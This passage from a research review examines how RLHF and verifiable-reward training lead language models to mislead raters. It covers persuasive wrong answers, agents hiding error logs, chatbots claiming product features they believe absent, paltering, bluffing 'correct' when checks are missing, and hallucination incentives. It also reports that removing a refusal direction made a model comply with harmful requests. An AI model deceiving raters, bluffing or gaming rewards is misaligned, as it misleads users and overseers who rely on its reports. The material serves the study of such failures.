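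They also tried to detect the misleading outputs from the models' internal activations. An earlier probe had scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance, at detecting flawed code from a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write such code when a trigger appeared in the prompt. On the models trained with RLHF, an improved version did little better than chance. A method that detects deliberately built deception may therefore miss other kinds. A simpler explanation is that the models may not have represented their wrong outputs as wrong. In that case they were closer to model C in the first section, which believes its false answer, than to model D, which doesn't, and the probe had no concealed knowledge to find.

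### What the models could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who wrote *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), had meant to build on the study. When they ran its published code for the reading task, the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly, as in the original study. But their models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that came with the code already answered B on 88.5% of questions.

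They traced this to the code, which cut each story off after fewer than 500 tokens. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it rated 86–88% of the shortened stories as lacking the information needed to answer the question. A policy that answered every answerable question correctly and guessed on the others would be right only about 57% of the time. It was therefore almost certain before training began that RLHF would barely improve correctness on the reading task.

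The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story. It therefore could not distinguish real quotations from invented ones, and could reward little except how convincing an argument sounded.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version of the reading experiment, giving both the policy and the reward model the full story. The original Llama 2 could not process texts that long, so they switched to Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights. They also had the policy reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's prompt to mark which quotations appeared in the story. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward.

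Because Chandna and colleagues had changed several things at once, they ran a further test that used the new model and prompts but left the text missing as before. Accuracy stayed near chance, which suggests that access to the story produced most of the gain in accuracy. But the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy disappeared even with the text missing. This contradicts their summary, which says the missing text entirely explains the pattern. The newer model or the new prompts must have removed it, but they did not test the two separately.

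They also did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether their corrected model would mislead people more or less than the original. A model whose accuracy stays near chance could still be learning to argue more persuasively. They did not retrain with the other reading reward, although it had the same flaw. For programming, they mainly checked for missing text, and found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens. That limit might have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. They had a small academic budget, and each reading run took eight high-end processors about three days.

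The original researchers replied that the reward model's limits were part of the design. A rater with little time cannot check a long article, they said, and earlier experiments had also used judges who couldn't see the passage. They said they had never prompted the models to deceive or rewarded deception as such. They added that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They acknowledged that where "unintended" begins is debatable.

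The reply explains the design better than it defends the claim. The paper presents its method as a standard RLHF pipeline and does not mention that the reward model lacked the story or that the policy received only the story's opening. As Chandna and colleagues point out, the judges in the earlier work had help, such as a tool that verified quotations. And the raters in Wen and colleagues' study had the story, so the reward model stood in for someone with less information than those raters.

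This kind of blindness might still be less artificial than it looks. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), at Salesforce, found that removing the problem statement barely changed the scores that leading reward models gave to solutions, but altering the numbers or breaking the flow of the reasoning changed them a lot. A reward model may therefore not use the relevant text even when it has it, though the text evidently helped in Chandna and colleagues' experiment.

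Nobody has disputed the human measurements, which show that raters accepted more wrong answers after training. Arguments shaped by a reward model that lacked the story convinced even people who had it. The programming result is less open to criticism than the reading results, because the two easiest tests do measure part of correctness and most problem descriptions were complete. The study no longer supports the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect by default, or any estimate of how large the effect would be in a well-built system. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

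### When the proxy stops tracking judgement

Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already measured the gap between $R^{\text{train}}$ and $R^{\text{human}}$ in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used InstructGPT's reward model in place of human raters, because human judgements would have cost too much for the number of measurements they wanted. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of the labels to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised policies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

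The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. Two formulas fitted the gold score's change from its starting value:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy and the method. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. With illustrative values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the gain in gold score peaks at 1 when $n$ is about 150. At $n = 60{,}000$, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, the gain would be 0.66.

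Random error in the proxy would not produce this fall. If the proxy score were true quality plus independent noise with the same spread, and both followed a bell curve, true quality would rise half as much as the proxy score and would never fall. A fall requires systematic errors, such as answers that score highly because they are bad in a way the proxy doesn't measure.

Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons both helped. A KL penalty like InstructGPT's did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, and had much the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the problem also occurs in methods like DPO, which train the policy directly on comparisons without a separate reward model,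 and that the same formula describes it, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much the number of comparisons matters. In their model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The problem resembles picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve when noisy comparisons are the only guide. Experiments with a 70-billion-weight gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons fitted the formula closely. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, further optimisation has no more information to draw on and risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes. Collecting more data raises the limit very slowly: going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 11%.

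All this concerns how well the proxy matches the judge, not whether the judge is right.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied the other gap mathematically, for raters who cannot observe everything a system did. In one example, an AI agent installs software and the rater sees only a log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. Whether this improves the agent's rating depends on how strongly the rater suspects that an error occurred when the log shows none.

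Their main result follows from simple bookkeeping. For a given policy, let $J$ be the average true value of what it does and $\hat{J}$ the average value that raters believe it has. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which raters overestimate, and $E^-$ the average amount by which they underestimate. Then

$$\hat{J} = J + E^+ - E^-$$

RLHF maximises $\hat{J}$. If the resulting policy has a lower $J$ than the best possible policy, its $\hat{J}$ must still be at least as high, since otherwise RLHF would have selected the best policy. Its $E^+$ must therefore be larger than the best policy's, or its $E^-$ smaller. The researchers call the first case deceptive inflation, because the policy makes things look better than they are. They call the second overjustification, because the policy corrects raters' underestimates of its work but does worse work in order to do so.

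Scott Emmons, one of the researchers, illustrated both on the AXRP podcast (*RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*) with the example of a child whose parents have told him to clean the house. The child can sweep the dirt under the couch, which is deceptive inflation. Or he can keep carrying the broom through the living room so that his parents notice him working, which takes longer and interrupts their television. A chatbot that pads a correct answer with evidence of its own thoroughness would be doing something similar.

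The definition of deceptive inflation does not refer to intentions or beliefs. A policy that finds a misleading habit by trial and error, and keeps it because raters reward it, counts as deceptive even if it has no representation of the rater. The theory therefore suits output-level training, but a proof of deceptive inflation does not show that a model is dishonest in the sense of contradicting its own beliefs. The theorem also describes only the policy that RLHF would reach in the limit, not how close a real training run comes to it.

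### Indifference to the truth

A shopping chatbot offers a simple test of such a rater. In experiments by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, the chatbot could see a table of each product's features, while the customer saw only the price and had to ask about the rest. The customer rated the conversation before finding out what the purchase was like. As training went on, satisfaction rose and the real value of the customers' choices fell, until on average they would have been better off buying nothing. The "customers" whose preferences trained the chatbot were simulated by a language model, Llama 3.1 70B. <br>

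The same group then examined what had happened to the truth in these chatbots. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, take the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech that is indifferent to whether it is true. They controlled what the chatbot knew about the feature the customer wanted, and counted how often it said that the cheapest product had it. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

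| What the chatbot knew | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To find out whether the chatbot had become confused or merely stopped reporting what it knew, they compared its claims with its beliefs. They estimated a belief $p$, between 0 and 1, by asking a separate multiple-choice question and reading off the probability the model gave to each answer. The claim $y$ is 1 if the chatbot says the product has the feature and 0 if it says it doesn't. Their Bullshit Index is

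$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

where $r$ is the correlation between beliefs and claims. Imagine ten products, with a belief of 0.9 for five of them and 0.1 for the other five. A chatbot that claims the feature only for the first five has an index of 0. If it also claims the feature for four of the others, the correlation drops to 0.33 and the index rises to 0.67. A chatbot that always said the opposite of what it believed would score 0 as well, since a consistent liar has to keep track of the truth.

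The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models still largely knew the truth but had become less committed to reporting it. Such a chatbot behaves like the first section's model A when the product has the feature and like model D when it doesn't. This is more direct evidence about honesty than Wen and colleagues had, although the belief estimate comes from the model's output and has the same limits as any consistency test.

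They also looked for paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, as when a salesman praises a fund's past returns and leaves out its risks. Paltering became more common after RLHF, and its estimated harm to the customer nearly doubled. These labels should be treated with more caution than the counts of false claims, because people asked to identify such language agreed with one another only slightly more often than they would by chance.

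The shopping experiments share a weakness with the reading experiment. The customer could not check anything before giving a rating, so a convincing falsehood carried almost no risk of a lower rating. The shopping experiments show that RLHF can lead a model to say things it does not appear to believe, but they do not show how often this happens in commercial products, whose developers use many other signals.

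Liang and colleagues also point to a remedy in *RLHS*, where they let the simulated customer see how the purchase turned out before rating the conversation. Satisfaction and real value to the customer then both rose, and the chatbot told the customer when no product had the screen resolution they wanted. Although its extra training covered only shopping, the chatbot also did better on TruthfulQA than the one trained on immediate ratings. Like OpenAI's promise to give weight to long-term satisfaction, this remedy helps only with falsehoods that the user eventually discovers.

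## Rewards that make models guess or bluff

An answer key would have solved the shopping customer's problem, because a program could have checked each of the chatbot's claims immediately. But even a key with no mistakes can reward a model for claiming knowledge it lacks. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, none in the right season. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, attribute such hallucinations, or confident, plausible falsehoods, partly to pretraining and partly to how developers grade models' answers.

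### What a wrong answer costs

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none, so a model maximizes its expected score by always guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks that influential leaderboards use or resemble, and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gives partial credit at best.

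Benchmarks influence training indirectly, because developers use the scores to choose data, algorithms and models. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) often applies the same marking scheme directly, as the reward during training.

The remedy is to charge for errors. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points, a model with confidence $p$ expects $p - (1-p)L$ from answering. Setting $L = t/(1-t)$ makes this positive exactly when $p > t$. The table gives the expected score for answering, where abstaining scores 0:

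| Threshold $t$ | Cost of an error | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web post about the research, shows how much the scoring rule matters by comparing two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini is slightly ahead on accuracy, but if each correct answer earns a point and each error loses one, it scores −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4. A model that never answered would score 0, which is higher than either.

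In a revised version for *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the team tested four leading models of late 2025 on SimpleQA, with and without a simple safeguard. The safeguard has the model answer twice and abstain if it judges the two answers inconsistent. These percentages follow from the published scores:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
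|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy in every model, so a developer who judges models by accuracy would reject it. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the marking scheme in each question, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and hold back when they do. With the scheme stated, the safeguard improved scores at every penalty they tried. This included a penalty of zero, where the models were told to guess and the safeguard picked the better of two answers.

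They concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could learn to respect the threshold on tests and still guess when a user asks an ordinary question.

### Why base models invent birthdays

Penalties can discourage guessing, but models already produce plausible wrong answers before fine-tuning. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model would produce them even if every sentence in its pretraining text were true.

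Their proof treats the model as a classifier. Take a collection of statements, half of them valid ones from the training distribution and half random plausible errors, and label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors. Then

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

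where $\text{err}$ is how often the model's own output is false, $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is how often the classifier is wrong, and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements. The link is easiest to see for an error that the classifier accepts. The model gives that error a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so it will sometimes write it. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It compares how much probability the model puts on the statements it labels valid with how often such statements occur in the training distribution.

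Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't. For facts like birthdays, the error rate is at least roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, because that share estimates how many such facts are missing from the training text. The exact bound subtracts corrections that shrink as the data grows. If 20% of birthday examples have a fact that appears only once and the model is calibrated, the bound is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for a hundred million.

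Kalai and colleagues regard hallucination as unavoidable only for well-calibrated base models. A model that answers "I don't know" to every question makes no errors, though it is a poor imitation of text in which people state birthdays. A program with a database and a calculator could also avoid errors by answering only the questions they cover and declining the rest.

The theory explains invented book and article references less well. As the *Nature* version acknowledges, publications tend to appear in many places, so few should be one-offs, yet models have often invented publications. The researchers suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles. That is plausible, but it does not follow from the theorem about one-off facts.

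### Calibration after post-training

In 2023, OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and colleagues reprint the result as support for their account of base models. The result covers one old model and the probabilities it gave to the letters A to D, so it does not show how much today's post-training damages calibration.

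The *Nature* experiment provides newer evidence, though only about finished models. All four models abstained more as the stated penalty for errors rose. But without the safeguard, their average scores were negative when the penalty was 3 or 9 points. With a 3-point penalty, a negative score means they were right on fewer than 75% of the questions they chose to answer, even though they had been told the scoring rule.

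Better calibration alone would not fix this. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, point out that a model which is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. To abstain well, a model needs discrimination, meaning higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the chance that a random right answer gets a higher confidence score than a random wrong one. Random scores would give 0.5, and published results on realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85.

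In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, Yona and colleagues found that cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was still about 28%. They argue that recent models hallucinate less mainly because they know more facts, and that models should express doubt that matches their internal uncertainty instead of simply answering or refusing. The trade-off between errors and lost answers is the strongest objection to treating hallucination purely as a problem of incentives, because it would remain large even under a perfect marking scheme.

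*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) goes further, arguing that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, has no internal state corresponding to ignorance. On this view, "I don't know" is just a phrase a model learns to produce in certain contexts. AUROCs well above 0.5 count against this claim because they show that models carry some information about which of their answers are wrong.

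Another gap in the argument is that it includes both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but no measure of how much each contributes, as *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out. Human feedback can also encourage either confidence or hedging. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that annotators often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, whereas InstructGPT's labelers may have taught it to hedge too much.

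### Paying for a claim that nobody checks

Guessing a birthday sometimes fails, but a bluff can be safer if the grader can't check it. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) worked out when reinforcement learning teaches a model to bluff, and tested their answer in more than 60 training runs.

In one of their tasks, a model sees a short Python function and a description of what it should do. Half of the functions are correct, and half contain a single planted mistake, such as `n - 2` where the formula needs `n - 1`. The model can answer "buggy" and supply a counterexample, an input on which the function fails. A program then runs the function on that input and gives a reward of $r$ if it fails and 0 otherwise. The model can instead answer "correct" and receive a reward of $b$ without any check. Tests can show that a program fails but not that it never will, so a test-based reward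 also rewards the answer "correct" when the tests miss a bug. The researchers reproduced this situation by leaving out tests that would have caught every planted mistake.

For a buggy function, "correct" is a bluff that always pays $b$. An honest attempt pays $r$ only if the counterexample works, which happens with probability $p$, so its average pay is $pr$. The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that beat the group's average reward. If $k$ of $n$ answers are bluffs, the average is $m = \frac{k b + (n-k)\,p r}{n}$, and the two kinds of answer differ from it by

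$$b - m = \frac{n-k}{n}\,(b - pr), \qquad pr - m = \frac{k}{n}\,(pr - b)$$

Whatever the mix, training favours honest attempts when $pr$ exceeds $b$ and bluffs when it does not. Honesty should therefore survive when

$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1$$

With $p = 0.77$, the reward for a verified answer must be at least $1/0.77$, or about 1.3, times the reward for an unchecked one. If the reward for bluffing is 0.6, a reward of 0.7 for a valid counterexample is too low, because it is worth only 0.54 on average. Raising it to 0.9 makes the average 0.69, which is more than the model would get by bluffing.

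This comparison leaves out the functions that really are correct. On those, "correct" is the right answer, and reinforcing it there makes the model more inclined to say it everywhere. Bottman and Oblomkov show that, to a first approximation, a training step makes the model more honest on buggy functions only when

$$\tilde p\, r > (1 + \kappa)\, b, \qquad \text{where } \kappa = \frac{s\,c}{b} \cdot \frac{W_o}{W_t}$$

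Here $\tilde p$ is the success rate, weighted towards functions on which the model's verdict still varies. $W_t$ and $W_o$ measure how much the verdict varies on buggy and on correct functions, respectively. If the model outputs "buggy" with probability $h$, a function adds $h(1-h)$ to the relevant measure, which is ¼ when $h = ½$ and 0 when $h$ is 0 or 1. $s$ measures how far an update on correct functions shifts the verdict on buggy ones, relative to an update on the buggy ones themselves. On correct functions, the reward for the right answer is $c$ higher than for the wrong one.

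If the model's verdicts vary equally on both kinds, it treats them alike ($s = 1$) and $c = b$, then $\kappa$ is 1 and the honest verdict needs twice the reward that the simple rule suggests. The two code models started close to this point. But as a model learns to consistently call correct functions correct, every answer in those groups earns the same reward, so there is nothing left to reinforce. $W_o$ then shrinks towards zero, and so does $\kappa$. The correction therefore affects the start of a run more than its end, and a run just above the simple threshold should first move towards bluffing and then back towards honest verdicts.

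### Collapses and recoveries

Most of the runs used a small logic language called Datalog as a cleaner substitute for code. The model must decide whether a goal follows from a list of facts and rules. It can answer "derivable" and give a proof, or answer "underivable" and list everything that does follow. Bluffing meant answering "derivable" without a valid proof, which the researchers deliberately rewarded with 0.6. They counted a model as honest on an underivable problem if it answered "underivable", even when its list was faulty.

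The model for which $p$ was 0.77 started out about 99% honest. When the reward for the verified answer was 1.04 times the reward for the bluff, honesty fell to 1–2% within 40 steps and then to zero. At 1.39 times, just above the threshold, honesty dipped and ended at 94–96%. Across seven combinations of model and task, no run above the simple threshold ended in collapse.

Some runs slightly below the threshold also ended up mostly honest. At a ratio of 1.23, honesty dropped in all four runs, as low as 6% in one, then recovered to 68–85% by step 160. The checker rewarded only valid lists, so the model got better at writing them. Its success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lowered the threshold to about 1.16. The "race" in the title is for honest attempts to improve before bluffs replace them.

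To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with a probability equal to the model's original success rate. The average reward was the same at first, but a valid list received no more than an invalid one. All nine lottery runs below the threshold collapsed, while five of the nine matching runs with the checker survived. For a harder version of the task, the researchers recorded a forecast in advance that each run with the checker would have only a 4–13% chance of recovering in time but would stay more honest than the lottery runs. The results matched the forecast, and final honesty was 20–47% with the checker and at most 0.2% with the lottery.

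### Paying too much for honesty

A developer can set the reward for a verified bug too high, contrary to what the simple rule suggests. The results below are for one code model with 3 billion weights and a $p$ of 0.735. The last column is the average of the two before it, since the test had equal numbers of buggy and correct functions.

| $pr/b$ | Buggy functions called buggy | Correct functions called correct | Verdicts right overall |
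|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 66% | 80% | 73% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 1.25 | 39%, still rising | 97% | 68% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 77% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 69% |

At a ratio of 3, the push towards answering "buggy" also affects the model's answers about functions that work. A second code model behaved similarly, calling only 52% of correct functions correct. In one run the researchers trained the first model on buggy functions alone, which removed the early dip. Within 30 steps it was calling every function buggy, which would have looked like complete success to a developer who measured only how often the model admitted to bugs.

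A better approach is to start with a high reward and cut it later. The researchers trained the Datalog model for 100 steps at $pr/b = 3$, which raised its success rate to 0.87. They then cut the ratio to 0.95, calculated with the original success rate, or 1.06 with the new one. Honesty stayed at 89–99% for the next 100 steps. On the harder task, they first trained a model by rewarding only valid proofs and lists. It then stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs at a ratio where the model without this first stage fell to 4–15%. The evidence for the schedule comes from one initial training run on each task.

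### What the collapsed models still represented

Bottman and Oblomkov tested whether a model that calls underivable problems derivable has lost the ability to tell them apart. They fitted a linear probe for derivability to the easier task's starting model and applied it, unchanged, to ten collapsed versions of that model. The probe still gave derivable problems higher scores than underivable ones, with an AUROC of 0.92–0.99. Each underivable problem was a derivable one with a single item changed in one rule, so the probe could not have separated them by length or number of rules.

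The researchers conclude that the models were bluffing, which would make them examples of the first section's model D. The evidence for this is slightly mixed. The scores of the underivable problems had also shifted upwards, and with its original cutoff the probe labelled 55–98% of them derivable, just as the model did. The collapsed models clearly kept the information that separates the two kinds of problem. Whether they still represented "underivable" as the answer depends on whether the relative scores or the original cutoff better captures a model's belief, and the researchers did not edit the activations to test which one affects the output.

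### From checkers to human raters

These experiments used RLVR on models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights, for at most a few hundred steps, and many settings had only one run. The figure of 1.3 is also specific to the version of GRPO used in the experiments. Standard GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group, which by the paper's calculation would let honesty persist in the same model whenever $r$ is larger than $b$.

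However, the comparison behind the rule assumes little more than a choice between a statement that earns a guaranteed reward because the grader can't check it and one that earns a larger reward only if it passes the check. RLHF can create the same choice. A labeler may reliably approve of "I reviewed the code and found no problems" but approve of a reported bug only if the explanation is convincing. A reward model trained on those approvals would score the reassurance well every time.

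The checker rescued some runs because it rewarded only valid evidence. RLHF might be worse in this respect, because labelers who cannot tell valid evidence from invalid would act more like the lottery, which never rescued a run below the threshold. But labelers can mark down an unsupported reassurance, and a reward model gives a range of scores instead of a fixed $b$. Since $p$ and $b$ are harder to read off a reward model than off a table of rewards, the rule is more useful for RLHF as a warning than as a forecast.

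### Training models to abstain

Abstention follows the same rule with the roles reversed. Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns $-\lambda$. Adding $\lambda$ to all three rewards preserves the differences between them. "I don't know" then earns a guaranteed $\lambda$, a right answer earns $1 + \lambda$ and a wrong answer earns 0. With $b = \lambda$ and $r = 1 + \lambda$, the condition $pr/b > 1$ becomes $\lambda < p/(1-p)$, which is the confidence threshold from the start of the section. In this case, a model that collapses falsely claims ignorance.

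Bottman and Oblomkov tried this on school maths problems with a small model that was right 70% of the time, which puts the critical penalty at 2.34. With a penalty of 0.6, the model abstained on 1–3% of new problems. With 2.9, it still answered 94%, because its accuracy improved during training, and it abstained mostly on problems it had found hard. With 9.4, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved eight times out of eight before training. This penalty corresponds to a threshold of about 0.9, one of the values that Kalai and colleagues suggest for tests, so a penalty that is reasonable in a test can evidently make a model abstain on almost everything when used as a training reward.

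*TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. If a group of eight answers has six wrong and two abstentions, the average reward is −0.75, so training reinforces the abstentions because they score above average. If the group has four right, two wrong and two abstentions, the average is 0.25 and training discourages the abstentions. Under 0-or-1 marking, the first group provides no training signal because every answer scores 0, and in the second group training discourages abstentions as much as wrong answers. In the experiments, models trained with 0-or-1 marking almost stopped abstaining, while the three-valued reward kept abstention at a meaningful level.

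Later methods mostly try to stop models from abstaining too much. As Bottman and Oblomkov describe them, KARL (2026) waits until the model has explored before training it to abstain, because a fixed three-valued reward can lock in early refusals. AWA-RL (2026) adjusts the reward for abstaining as training proceeds, and TIAR (2026) bases that reward on how often the model's sampled answers are right.

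Another approach has the model state a confidence $q$ and subtracts a Brier score from the reward. The Brier score is the squared difference between $q$ and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A model that is right 60% of the time loses 0.24 on average if it says 60% and 0.33 if it says 90%. This penalty encourages accurate confidence without forcing the model to choose between answering and refusing. However, a model that is poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones could still score fairly well by always stating its average accuracy.

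### How often leading models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a prominent test from Artificial Analysis, covers more than 40 topics and subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones, so guessing raises a model's expected score only when its confidence is above 50%. When the test launched in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

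Artificial Analysis's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct, including refusals. A model that gets 90 questions right and 10 wrong therefore has a hallucination rate of 100%, because it never refused to answer. A model with 20 right, 40 wrong and 40 refusals has a rate of 50%, even though it made four times as many mistakes.

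In results from earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with a net score of 33, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 with 26 and GPT-5.5 with 20. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, so it would have come first on a leaderboard that counted only right answers. Its net score implies that it answered about 37% of the questions wrongly and left only about 6% unanswered or partly answered, which gives a hallucination rate of around 86%.

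All three companies have since released newer models. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed test questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Comparing scores from before and after the change therefore does not show whether models have become more willing to say that they don't know.

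## What fine-tuning changes inside a model

The bluffing models in the previous section still contained information that distinguished the two kinds of problem, although their answers no longer reflected it. Many researchers suspect that post-training often works this way, changing a model's outputs much more than its internal representations. The best-known version of this idea is the superficial alignment hypothesis. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Zhou and colleagues, who wrote in 2023 that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training". In Zhou and colleagues' view, post-training mainly teaches the model which formats to use with people.

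If that is right, a base model and the assistant built from it should be similar inside. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with their developers' finished "Instruct" versions and with versions that had gone through SFT only.

### Swapping activations between runs

In activation patching, researchers copy some activations from one run of a model into another and check whether the output changes, to find out which activations matter for an answer. Du and colleagues used pairs of sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". The prompt gave four worked examples, then one of the sentences, then "This statement is:", and the model continued with TRUE or FALSE.

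1. Run the model on the Paris sentence and save the activation vector at every layer and token position.
2. Run it on the Seattle sentence and save those vectors too.
3. Run the Seattle sentence again, but replace one vector with its counterpart from the Paris run, and record $\log \frac{P(\text{TRUE})}{P(\text{FALSE})}$.

The third step is repeated for every layer and position. Suppose that replacing the vector at the city's name in one layer raises the probability of TRUE from 2% to 90%, with FALSE making up the rest. The log ratio of TRUE to FALSE then rises from −3.9 to 2.2, so that vector must have carried information the model used. A probe alone can't establish that the model used the information.

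Averaged over many pairs, the large effects occurred at the city, the country and the last token of the prompt. The maps for the base and post-trained models were nearly the same, with correlations from 0.98 to 0.998 across seven sets of statements in the Llama family. This held even for the set that used facts from the SFT data. Mistral's correlations were at least 0.97, except on one set where the SFT model did so badly that patching could not locate anything.

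These correlations slightly overstate how similar the maps are. Before comparing them, Du and colleagues set everything in the lower half of the range to zero and rounded the rest to steps of 0.1, which removes small differences. Even then, single positions differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. It is safe to conclude only that the strongest effects stay where they were.

Post-training can also change how a model represents facts without changing where it stores them. When Du and colleagues copied activations from the base model into the post-trained one, the patch almost always worked, but it often failed in the other direction. The post-trained model could evidently still use the base model's representation of a fact and had also developed representations that the base model could not use.

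### Truth carries over, refusal mostly does not

Du and colleagues next looked for a direction in the activations that corresponds to truth. They took the average activation over true statements and subtracted the average over false ones:

$$t = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{true}}|}\sum_{s \in D_{\text{true}}} h(s) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{false}}|}\sum_{s \in D_{\text{false}}} h(s)$$

The vector $t$ can serve as a linear probe. Adding it to the activations or subtracting it from them can also steer the model towards TRUE or FALSE. A refusal direction was built in the same way from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests.

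The truth directions of the base, SFT and Instruct models had a high cosine similarity, meaning that they pointed almost the same way. The base model's refusal direction had a very low similarity to the other two. The transfer tests on Llama-3.1-8B Instruct show the same contrast:

| Test on the Instruct model | With its own direction | With the base model's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Truth probe, statements about cities | 94.7% correct | 95.9% correct |
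| Truth probe, assorted scientific facts | 82.5% correct | 80.9% correct |
| Steering answers about cities (1 = largest possible shift) | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Harmless requests refused after adding the refusal direction | 100% | 8% |
| Harmful requests refused after removing the refusal direction | 1% | 95% |

Without any intervention, the Instruct model refused 98% of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. Swapping in the base model's truth probe changed accuracy by between −2.3 and +3.8 points across the six sets of true-or-false statements.

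The evidence that refusal comes from post-training is weaker than the evidence that truth comes from pretraining, because the refusal comparison is less clean.

 

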